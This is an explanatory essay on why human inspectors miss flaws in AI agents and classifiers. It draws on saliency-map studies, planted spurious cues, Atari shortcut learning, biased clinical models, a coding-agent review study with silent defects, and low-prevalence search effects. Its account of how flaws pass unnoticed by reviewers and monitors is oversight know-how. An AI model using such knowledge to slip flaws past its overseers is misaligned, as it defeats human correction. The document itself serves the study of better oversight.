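People search with a template, a mental description of the target, and they notice things that match it and tend to filter out the rest. Hults and colleagues describe experiments in which people followed black shapes moving around a screen and ignored white ones. When an unexpected grey shape crossed the screen, they noticed it more often if it was dark than if it was light. When they followed the white shapes instead, they noticed the light grey shape more often. In a similar task, about 30% of people missed a red cross, even though nothing else on the screen was red.

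This helps explain how radiologists could miss the gorilla. As Wolfe points out, they were looking for small, round, white nodules, and the gorilla was big, irregular and black.

Someone inspecting a saliency map probably searches for bright colour in an odd place. That search suits the hint pixels in Breakout but not an uncoloured pedestrian. The inspector may well look at the pedestrian, since people on a road attract attention, but see nothing unusual and move on. Nobody has tested this with agents, but it follows from the experiments with grey shapes.

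Telling inspectors to watch for anything strange is unlikely to help much, because it gives them no definite template. In laboratory searches, people missed many items from broad categories even though they knew that they were looking for them. Wolfe, Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, therefore call these misses simple search errors, not inattentional blindness. (They use "search error" here for any miss during a search, whether or not the person looked at the target.)

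Researchers disagree about why people sometimes look at an object and don't report it. They may never have consciously seen it, or they may have seen it and forgotten it before anyone asked. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six possibilities in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*. If forgetting is part of the problem, inspectors could reduce it by taking notes during a clip instead of answering questions at the end.

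### A test with flawed image classifiers

The closest test with AI models is in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which used image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. A classifier doesn't act over time or pursue a goal, but it can rely on an irrelevant cue, much as the Breakout agent relied on hint pixels.

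The classifiers estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, graded arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, or identified dog breeds. To plant a flaw, the researchers added a cue to the training pictures of one category, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. The cue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

They then checked whether each classifier had learned the flaw. They took pictures without the cue that the classifier had put in other categories, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the category linked to it. They counted a classifier as flawed if more than 85% of the pictures moved, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

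The researchers used three measures to compare saliency maps by computer:

- **Detection when the cue is known.** They gave the flawed classifier a picture with the cue and compared its map with an ideal map that coloured only the cue. High similarity is good.
- **Similarity when the cue is unknown.** They gave a flawed and a sound classifier the same picture without the cue and compared the two maps. High similarity is bad, because nothing on the flawed classifier's map would alert an inspector.
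- **False alarms.** They made the same comparison on a picture with the cue. High similarity is bad here too, because the sound classifier would appear to rely on the cue.

The similarity score is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays, using four kinds of gradient map:

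| Type of map | Tag known | Tag unknown | False alarm with tag | Blur known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

When the tag was in the picture, the flawed classifiers' maps highlighted it fairly well. The maps were much worse at showing reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew this was the cue. Guided Backprop highlighted known tags best but had the worst scores for unknown tags and false alarms.

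The false alarms are a serious problem because the maps of sound classifiers often highlighted the tag too. In the dog task, the sound classifiers' gradient maps were even closer to the ideal "only the tag" map (0.76) than the flawed classifiers' maps (0.71). An inspector therefore can't conclude from a bright tag that the classifier relies on it.

The scores for unknown tags are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a cue the inspector doesn't know about. But for three of the four methods, the maps of flawed and sound classifiers were only weakly similar, so there was a difference to find. Judging whether that difference was meaningful would also require knowing how much the maps of two sound classifiers differ. An inspector with only the flawed classifier's map would have nothing to compare it with.

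The study also tested two explanations that aren't saliency maps. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a concept affects the classifier's score for a category. The user has to choose the concept and supply example pictures of it, such as wrists or hospital tags. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, TCAV found no significant difference between flawed and sound classifiers.

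The other method ranks the training pictures by how much they influenced a decision. An inspector could use it to discover the tag, but only by starting with a tagged picture and noticing that the most influential training pictures had tags too.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible irrelevant cues. Within each group, some people saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training pictures, while others saw only the classifier's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

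| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to clearly reject the flawed classifier. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. People who saw influential training pictures also gave the sound classifier a 3, so those pictures seem to have made them more doubtful in general without helping them identify the flaw.

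Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifier, and the researchers claim this success only for visible cues. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps still rated it 3. Those who saw no explanation preferred the flawed classifier to the sound one, so the warning alone did not help.

The medians also give a rough idea of the miss rate. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as reporting the classifier, a median of 3 or 4 means at least half the participants missed the flaw. This happened in every flawed condition except TCAV with a warning, where at least half caught it.

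Some participants who missed the flaw may have noticed the cue on the map and decided it was harmless, rather than failed to recognise it. The researchers didn't track participants' eyes, so they can't rule this out. TCAV may have worked better because it gives a score for each named concept, so a warned participant could check the cue's score without having to recognise the cue in a coloured picture.

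Most students who saw maps of the Breakout agents named the hint pixels without being warned, but they had a sound agent for comparison, and the hint pixels appeared in every frame. Participants judging classifiers had a more open-ended task, which is probably closer to a real inspection.

### Information that people may not notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disagree that explanations are uninformative about unknown cues and criticise the measures that Adebayo's team used. They tested the measure for unknown cues on artificial maps, some that perfectly showed what a flawed or sound classifier relied on and others that were random noise. The perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure hardly distinguished them.

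Their alternative is to train a program to tell flawed classifiers from sound ones using only the explanations:

1. Train 100 flawed and 100 sound classifiers on simple pictures of shapes. The planted cue is a small square in a corner, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture.
2. Make explanations for 70 classifiers of each kind, and train the program to predict which kind each explanation came from.
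3. Test the program on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. Its accuracy is the score, and guessing would give 50%.

With saliency maps, the program was right 72–83% of the time on one set of pictures and 99–100% on another. On the second set, it was at least 98% accurate even for pictures from an unrelated category that didn't contain the cue. Cardozo and colleagues write that these maps contain no obvious sign that a person could use to spot the flaw.

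They didn't test people, so that is their own judgement. But it's plausible, because the program had advantages that an inspector lacks. It learned from 140 classifiers already labelled as flawed or sound, and the flawed ones all had the flaw it would later have to detect. It could also use small differences in brightness spread over many pixels, which might look like noise to a person.

The two studies also rank the explanations differently. Concept-based explanations contained the least information in Cardozo's comparison, with an accuracy of 57–74%, but only they led people to reject a flawed classifier in Adebayo's study. The studies used different concept methods and different pictures, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, an explanation with less information may be more useful if people can read it.

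Researchers sometimes assume that people will notice a flaw if an explanation contains evidence of it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise emotion in speech partly from added coughs. The explanations located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the explanations would "effectively expose the problem" to a developer who didn't know about it. But the score measures how well the explanations match the coughs, not whether a developer would notice or understand the match. The explanation of a model trained without the coughs also gave them some importance, so a developer could see the same sign in a model that doesn't have the flaw.

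Developers could still train a program on agents with planted flaws and use it to screen new agents for the same flaws. This would be slow, since it needs many agents and a single one can take a long time to train. Cardozo's team trained and tested their program on the same cue, so it would also be unwise to rely on such a program for a kind of flaw it had never seen.

### Giving the inspector something to recognise

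Inspectors can list what a competent driver would respond to. Before they see any maps, they can also list possible flaws, such as reacting to billboards or following the car in front instead of the road. Each listed flaw gives them something more specific to look for than "anything odd".

The list works best if the inspector has to answer every item. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (2020) tested several ways to reduce misses when people search for both specific pictures and broad categories. Extra trials that reminded people of the categories didn't help, and neither did separate responses for pictures and categories. Only a full checklist, with a response for every target, significantly reduced the misses. People using it still missed 18% of the category targets.

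The inspector also needs pictures that contain the suspected cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise making the map for the output that the cue is suspected of triggering. If a billboard might make a car brake, the inspector should look at frames with a billboard and a map that explains braking. A map that explains steering may not show the flaw.

Developers can often test the suspicion without relying on visual inspection. They can paste a billboard into frames where the agent wasn't going to brake and count how often it brakes, as Adebayo's team did with tags on X-rays. *UNMASK* (2026) uses an easier first check for text classifiers, which needs no altered inputs. It takes existing examples that contain the cue but where the answer associated with it is wrong, then checks whether the classifier gives that answer more often than it does without the cue.

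For the car, developers could collect frames with a billboard but no reason to brake. If the agent braked in 60 of 100 such frames and in 5 of 100 similar frames without a billboard, they would have good reason to investigate. This test is harder with agents than with text, because someone has to decide the right action for each frame.

Finally, the inspector should compare the maps with those of a sound agent. Sound classifiers' maps also highlighted the hospital tag, so a bright billboard means little on its own. It is more suspicious if the billboard is much darker on the map of an agent that doesn't rely on billboards. Developers could train such an agent by placing billboards at random, so that billboards no longer predict when to brake. That agent would be a fair comparison for billboards, though it might have other flaws.

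None of this helps much with a flaw that nobody thought of. It won't be on the list, so nobody will look for frames that reveal it or train an agent without it. Searching for candidates automatically could help, but the methods for doing so also miss some flaws. Adebayo and colleagues examined one called ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and treats the segments as possible concepts. It separated the hospital tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

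Newer methods look inside the network. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes one for image classifiers that searches for concepts the network relies on to identify a category but that rarely appear with that category in unbiased data. The paper gives examples of irrelevant cues the method found for freight cars and hummingbirds without people labelling the concepts first. But the method depends on having data without the misleading pattern. If every available picture of a freight car contained the same background, that background wouldn't stand out as rare. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting such cues a significant challenge, and reports that one popular family of methods often fails on data unlike the training data.

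Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with different expectations or goals, because one person may be looking for something that another doesn't expect. A team inspecting a driving agent could ask one person to look for irrelevant cues, another to look for ignored hazards, and a third to work out the agent's goal without seeing the developers' description of it. This would cover more possible flaws than giving everyone the same list, though nobody seems to have tested how many more flaws the team would catch.

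## Dismissing what was seen

Some inspectors notice the odd highlight and still pass the agent, much as at least three students did with the hint pixels in Breakout. They may have thought of a harmless reason for it. A saliency map shows which parts of the image an agent responds to but not why, so viewers have to supply the reason themselves and can get it wrong. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers hardly ever test the reasons they supply.

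### Explanations that nobody tested

Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. These papers made 46 claims, all about Atari games. Every claim relied on interpreting the coloured areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further evidence.

Some of the explanations show how easily a viewer can excuse a strange map. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake a set number of cars each day. Zhao Yang and colleagues saw the colour move from the cars to the counter when 13 cars remained, and wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". The shift may be harmless, but an agent that stops responding to other cars near the end could crash into them. In Seaquest, Tom Zahavy and colleagues saw colour on a diver and concluded that the agent had mistaken the diver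 for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it's unclear what observation could prove that explanation wrong.

Researchers did test some claims, and their tests were simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Christian Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for air. They ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

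The survey is several years old and covers only a few papers, so researchers may test their claims more often now. But according to Saulières, saliency maps are still the most common way to explain an agent's individual actions.

### Turning a story into a prediction

In Breakout, the player can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it to hit the bricks from behind. Atrey and colleagues show a frame in which the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. This fits a popular interpretation that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

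They recommend writing such a story in three parts: what is coloured, what the agent has learned, and what it does as a result. Here, the bricks are coloured, the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If that is true, the colour should follow the tunnel when somebody moves it. If the agent is only sensitive to that part of the screen, the colour should fade instead. The original frame can't show which is true, because both would produce the same bright patch.

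To move the tunnel, the researchers used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object before the game draws the screen. Blurring, by contrast, creates pictures that the game could never show, and a network may react to them unpredictably. The experimenter also has to choose a change that keeps the feature the explanation is about. Shifting the whole wall sideways preserves the tunnel, but moving the player may change several things at once, making it impossible to tell which one mattered.

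The colour didn't follow the tunnel when the researchers mirrored the wall, either alone or together with the ball and paddle. When they slid the wall sideways in steps, the tunnel became less bright towards the left and brighter towards the right. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so the original frame was poor evidence that the agent generally aimed at tunnels. However, the researchers measured colour, not where the ball went. Counting shots at tunnels in different places would test aiming more directly.

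### Two stories about Amidar

The other tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player moves through a network of passages and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, possibly because the agent used the score to look up its next move. This would work because the game always runs the same way.

Atrey and colleagues changed only the score shown on the screen. In different versions, they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, typically because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright in the saliency maps as before. For all three kinds of saliency map they tried, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness never exceeded 0.29.

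The agent therefore did depend on the score, which shouldn't matter, but the score's brightness in the visual explanation gave little indication of when this dependence hurt its play. An inspector who assumed that the agent would naturally watch the score would have dismissed a real flaw.

The second story, based on enemies seeming brighter when they were close, was that the agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them. In the blur maps for the recorded frames, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies, so distance accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. The recorded frames did contain a weak pattern, but distance had little or no effect on brightness.

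The experiments covered only one type of agent and two games, so they don't show how often such stories are wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use saliency maps to find ideas worth testing, not to confirm them.

### A highlight with a good excuse

In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the computer opponent constantly follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. These agents scored highly in the normal game, but when the researchers hid the opponent, they failed even to catch the ball.

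The saliency map colours the ball and both paddles, as it might for a sound agent. An inspector who wonders why the opponent's paddle is coloured could sensibly conclude that the agent watches it to see where to aim, as a good player would. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes this as an "undetectable shortcut".

Delfosse's team found the flaw by building agents whose decisions people can read as rules about named quantities, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle. They could then correct it by removing the opponent's position from the distances the agents used. For an ordinary network, though, changing the game is the more practical test.

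Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this on a much larger scale. They made more than 200 variations of Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory, and most were meant to be easier than the originals. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In one version of Freeway, a road-crossing game, all the cars are stopped.

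More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games, then played both the original and a variation. Human scores rose on 13 of the games. IMPALA, which adapted best of the standard learning algorithms, lost over half its performance on 10 of them. Some of these failures may have occurred because the changed screen differed from what the network was trained on, rather than because its policy depended on incidental features of the game. Still, such policies seem to be common enough that an inspector shouldn't be quick to excuse a strange highlight.

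The Pong case is also unusual because researchers found out what the agents were relying on. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* notes that trained networks normally come with no independent record of their real mechanism, so an explanation can be "plausible, confident, and wrong" without anyone being able to tell. The paper presents a rebuilt Atari console so that others can test explanation methods on a complex machine whose every operation is known, although it doesn't provide the same knowledge of the agents that play on it.

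### Clinicians who followed a biased model

In a randomised 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians maps on which the flaw was plainly visible. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

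Clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI. For six others, they also saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes an example in which the model's explanation map colours the bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

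| Predictions shown | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have slightly increased the loss or prevented nearly two thirds of it. The study gives no good reason to rely on the maps as a safeguard, though it doesn't prove that they were useless.

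The clinicians were asked to diagnose patients, not to judge whether the model was sound, so their results are limited evidence about inspectors. A clinician could have noticed the coloured bones, distrusted the model and still got a difficult diagnosis wrong. Others may not have looked at the map, so the results don't give a miss rate for the flaw or show how many clinicians saw it and dismissed it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased against or towards certain groups of patients. Inspectors whose job is to look for flaws should be more aware of this.

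The lesson applies more to people who see maps while using a system for something else, such as an operator who supervises a robot and has a job to finish. But asking people to judge the model isn't enough on its own. Participants in the dog-breed experiment were asked to do that, and those who saw saliency maps still gave the flawed classifier a middling rating.

Saliency maps may also add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not significant.

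### Changing one's mind after seeing a map

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded people's answers before and after they saw a heatmap, so we can see when someone dismissed a correct answer. In the study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked at X-rays of arms and hands. They first said whether an image showed a pathology, such as a fracture, then saw a heatmap and answered again. After going through all the images in an examination, they learned the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

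Students reported that the heatmap changed their minds 23.5% of the time, and qualified radiographers reported this 14.3% of the time. The verdict changed their minds more often, at 32.7% for students and 19.3% for radiographers.

When a pathology was present, average accuracy across the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the verdict. Since participants could only answer yes or no, the fall means that more of them withdrew a correct report of a fracture than added one. Rainey and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be too coarse to help and may have confused participants.

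The size of this effect is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives a smaller fall for all participants, from 62.7% to 58.5%. Participants used their own devices, and 40 of the 94 used a phone. Before any AI feedback, they were right only about 52% of the time. Many of their answers may therefore have been close to guesses, which people change easily.

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% at the start to 57.5% after the verdict. Both groups' trust in AI also fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 by the end of the study. They had apparently noticed that the system was unreliable, but this general doubt didn't protect them from its wrong answers.

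### Checks that could not expose the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, shows more precisely where a review goes wrong. Its 36 participants each worked on six short programming tasks. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. They also had to run ready-made tests, and were told that these covered only basic functionality. In two of the six tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests.

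One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error. Nor would a seemingly relevant test with a cancelled charge, because the code handled cancelled charges correctly. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have got a balance of $50 instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known result. The table shows how far they got in each case.

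| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the ready-made tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it in some other way | 2 |

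In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Only five people had the evidence and misread it, which is the closest equivalent to Kundel's decision error. Most of the others had done some checking and accepted the code because they found no problem.

Participants' confidence did not indicate when they had failed. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they failed to fix. In the hardest task, only one of 12 people fixed the defect, yet average confidence was 4.08. Towers and colleagues found a similarly weak link between confidence and accuracy with saliency maps.

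The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness also helped somewhat, but only for comparing one person's work across tasks. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A review team could use such ratings to choose which of an inspector's decisions to recheck, but not to decide which inspector to trust.

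After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to make additional checks. They recognised the defect more often. Their checks also seemed better targeted, but that improvement could be due to chance. Practice may also have contributed to the rise.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

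Nobody has repeated this experiment with saliency maps. Code is in some ways easier to review than a game-playing agent, because a participant can run a test and compare the result with the requirements.

A clearer display may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

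### Evidence that looks the same either way

The common mistake is to accept evidence that would look much the same whether or not the flaw existed. The supplied billing example could give the right total with or without the refund defect, and the Pong map highlights the opponent whether the agent is planning a shot or copying the opponent's position. Jabbour's maps did differ between biased and sound models, but many clinicians seem to have relied on the prediction, and "pneumonia" looks the same from either model.

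Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a piece of evidence is worth:

odds of a flaw afterwards = odds of a flaw before × (chance of this evidence if the agent is flawed ÷ chance of this evidence if it is sound)

Suppose an inspector thinks a Pong agent has a 50% chance of being flawed. If 95% of flawed agents and 95% of sound ones produce a map with the ball and both paddles coloured, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, and the inspector's estimate should still be 50% after seeing such a map. Ten more maps like it wouldn't change that, although they might well make the inspector feel more certain.

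Now suppose the inspector hides the opponent, and that 90% of sound agents but only 20% of flawed ones still return the ball. If the agent returns it, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.22, and the chance of a flaw falls to 18%. If the agent misses, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8, and the chance rises to 89%. These percentages are invented, but with any similar numbers the inspector would learn more from one changed game than from a large collection of ordinary maps.

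Inspectors can apply this without doing the calculation. Before accepting a harmless explanation for a highlight, they can write down what they would expect to see if that explanation were true and what they would expect to see if the agent were flawed. If the two descriptions match, the inspectors need a different scene or a changed game to distinguish the two possibilities. They still have to suspect the right flaw.

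## When flawed agents are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In agent review, prevalence is the share of inspected agents that are flawed. It was 50% in the experiments with pairs of agents, but it could be far lower in a real review.

Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the increase from 7% to 30% as a fourfold rise in the miss rate.

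Training doesn't seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players search luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An inspector who regularly finds agents relying on hint pixels could therefore still often miss one that ignores pedestrians, if that flaw is much rarer.

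The problem is worse when inspectors review individual clips. If 2% of agents are flawed, and the flaw shows in a tenth of a flawed agent's clips, only one clip in 500 shows a flaw.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's breast screening under invented names. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this phase, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

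| | Cancers missed | Normal cases reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the cancers were visible.

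The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient would be called back because of their answers. That alone could have made them readier to report something. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have worked against the result. They also say a cleaner experiment isn't possible, because raising prevalence to 50% in a clinic would be obvious to everyone, and reaching 1% in a laboratory would mean asking radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms.

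### Why a sensible inspector misses more

Signal detection theory, used earlier to compare pairs with single agents, shows that it can be reasonable to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. An inspector's sensitivity, or d′ (read "d-prime"), measures how well the inspector can tell flawed agents from sound ones. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion that flawed agents arouse and the average that sound agents arouse. The decision threshold is the level of suspicion at which the inspector reports an agent. An inspector can move this threshold without becoming any better or worse at telling agents apart.

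Put the average for sound agents at 0 and the average for flawed agents at 2, so that d′ = 2. If the inspector wants as many correct answers as possible, the threshold should be at the point where an agent is equally likely to be sound or flawed. By Bayes' rule, that point is:

threshold = d′/2 + ln(share of sound agents ÷ share of flawed agents) ÷ d′

At 50% prevalence, sound and flawed agents are equally common, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero and the threshold is 1.0, halfway between the two groups' average levels of suspicion. At 2% prevalence, there are 49 sound agents for every flawed one. The logarithm of 49 is 3.89, so the threshold rises to 1 + 3.89/2 ≈ 2.95, above the average level of suspicion for flawed agents.

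| Share of agents that are flawed | Best threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 83% | 0.2% |

If 20 of 1,000 agents were flawed, this inspector would catch three or four of them and wrongly report one or two sound agents. About 98.2% of the inspector's answers would be correct. Someone who passed every agent without looking would be correct 98% of the time, so a review team that rewards inspectors for their share of correct answers is rewarding them for passing almost every agent.

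The best threshold is lower if a miss is worse than a false alarm. It then depends on the ratio of sound to flawed agents divided by how many times worse a miss is. If a miss is ten times as bad, 49 becomes 4.9 and the threshold drops to about 1.8. The inspector then misses 42% of flawed agents and wrongly reports 3.6% of sound ones. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the threshold returns to 1.0. The inspector then catches about 17 of the 20 flawed agents but also reports about 155 sound ones, so nine out of ten reports are wrong. That might be acceptable if the team can check each report with a quick test in a changed game, but not if each report leads to weeks of work.

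Inspectors may not adjust fully even when they know misses have serious consequences. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

Experiments suggest that people do change their threshold when prevalence changes. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied prevalence during a search task. Both the decision threshold and the time people took to answer "no target" changed with prevalence, while d′ stayed the same. They concluded that rare targets make people demand more evidence before calling an item a target and, separately, give up the search sooner.

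In Kundel's scheme, the stricter threshold should produce more decision errors and stopping sooner should produce more search errors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rarer.

The meta-analysis supports the change in threshold. Caruso and colleagues found an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "no target" at low prevalence compared with medium prevalence, and no significant change in d′. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso's team also couldn't get the necessary data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

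A change in threshold only partly explains the mammography results. The laboratory error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.79. If the threshold alone had moved until the radiologists missed 30% of cancers, false alarms should have fallen to about 10%, or five of the 50 normal cases, but there were ten. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, which would add misses without removing false alarms, but a difference of five cases is too small to show whether they did.

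Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. For moving displays, which are closer to agent video, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses to how strong a signal must be before people respond to it, not to ending the search early. If that applies to agent video, making inspectors watch longer wouldn't solve the problem.

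### Why results from pairs do not carry over

People who know that one of two agents is flawed have a reason to keep looking, and they can't pass both. In routine review, flawed agents are rare, so an inspector can pass every agent and usually be right.

By the same formula, the best result in the Space Invaders study corresponds to a d′ of about 1.81 and a miss rate of 18% for single agents when half are flawed. If only 2% were flawed, an inspector with the same sensitivity who aimed for the most correct answers would miss 89% of the flawed agents. The Breakout result with the maps corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.71, and an inspector with that sensitivity would get the most answers right at 2% prevalence by passing practically every agent.

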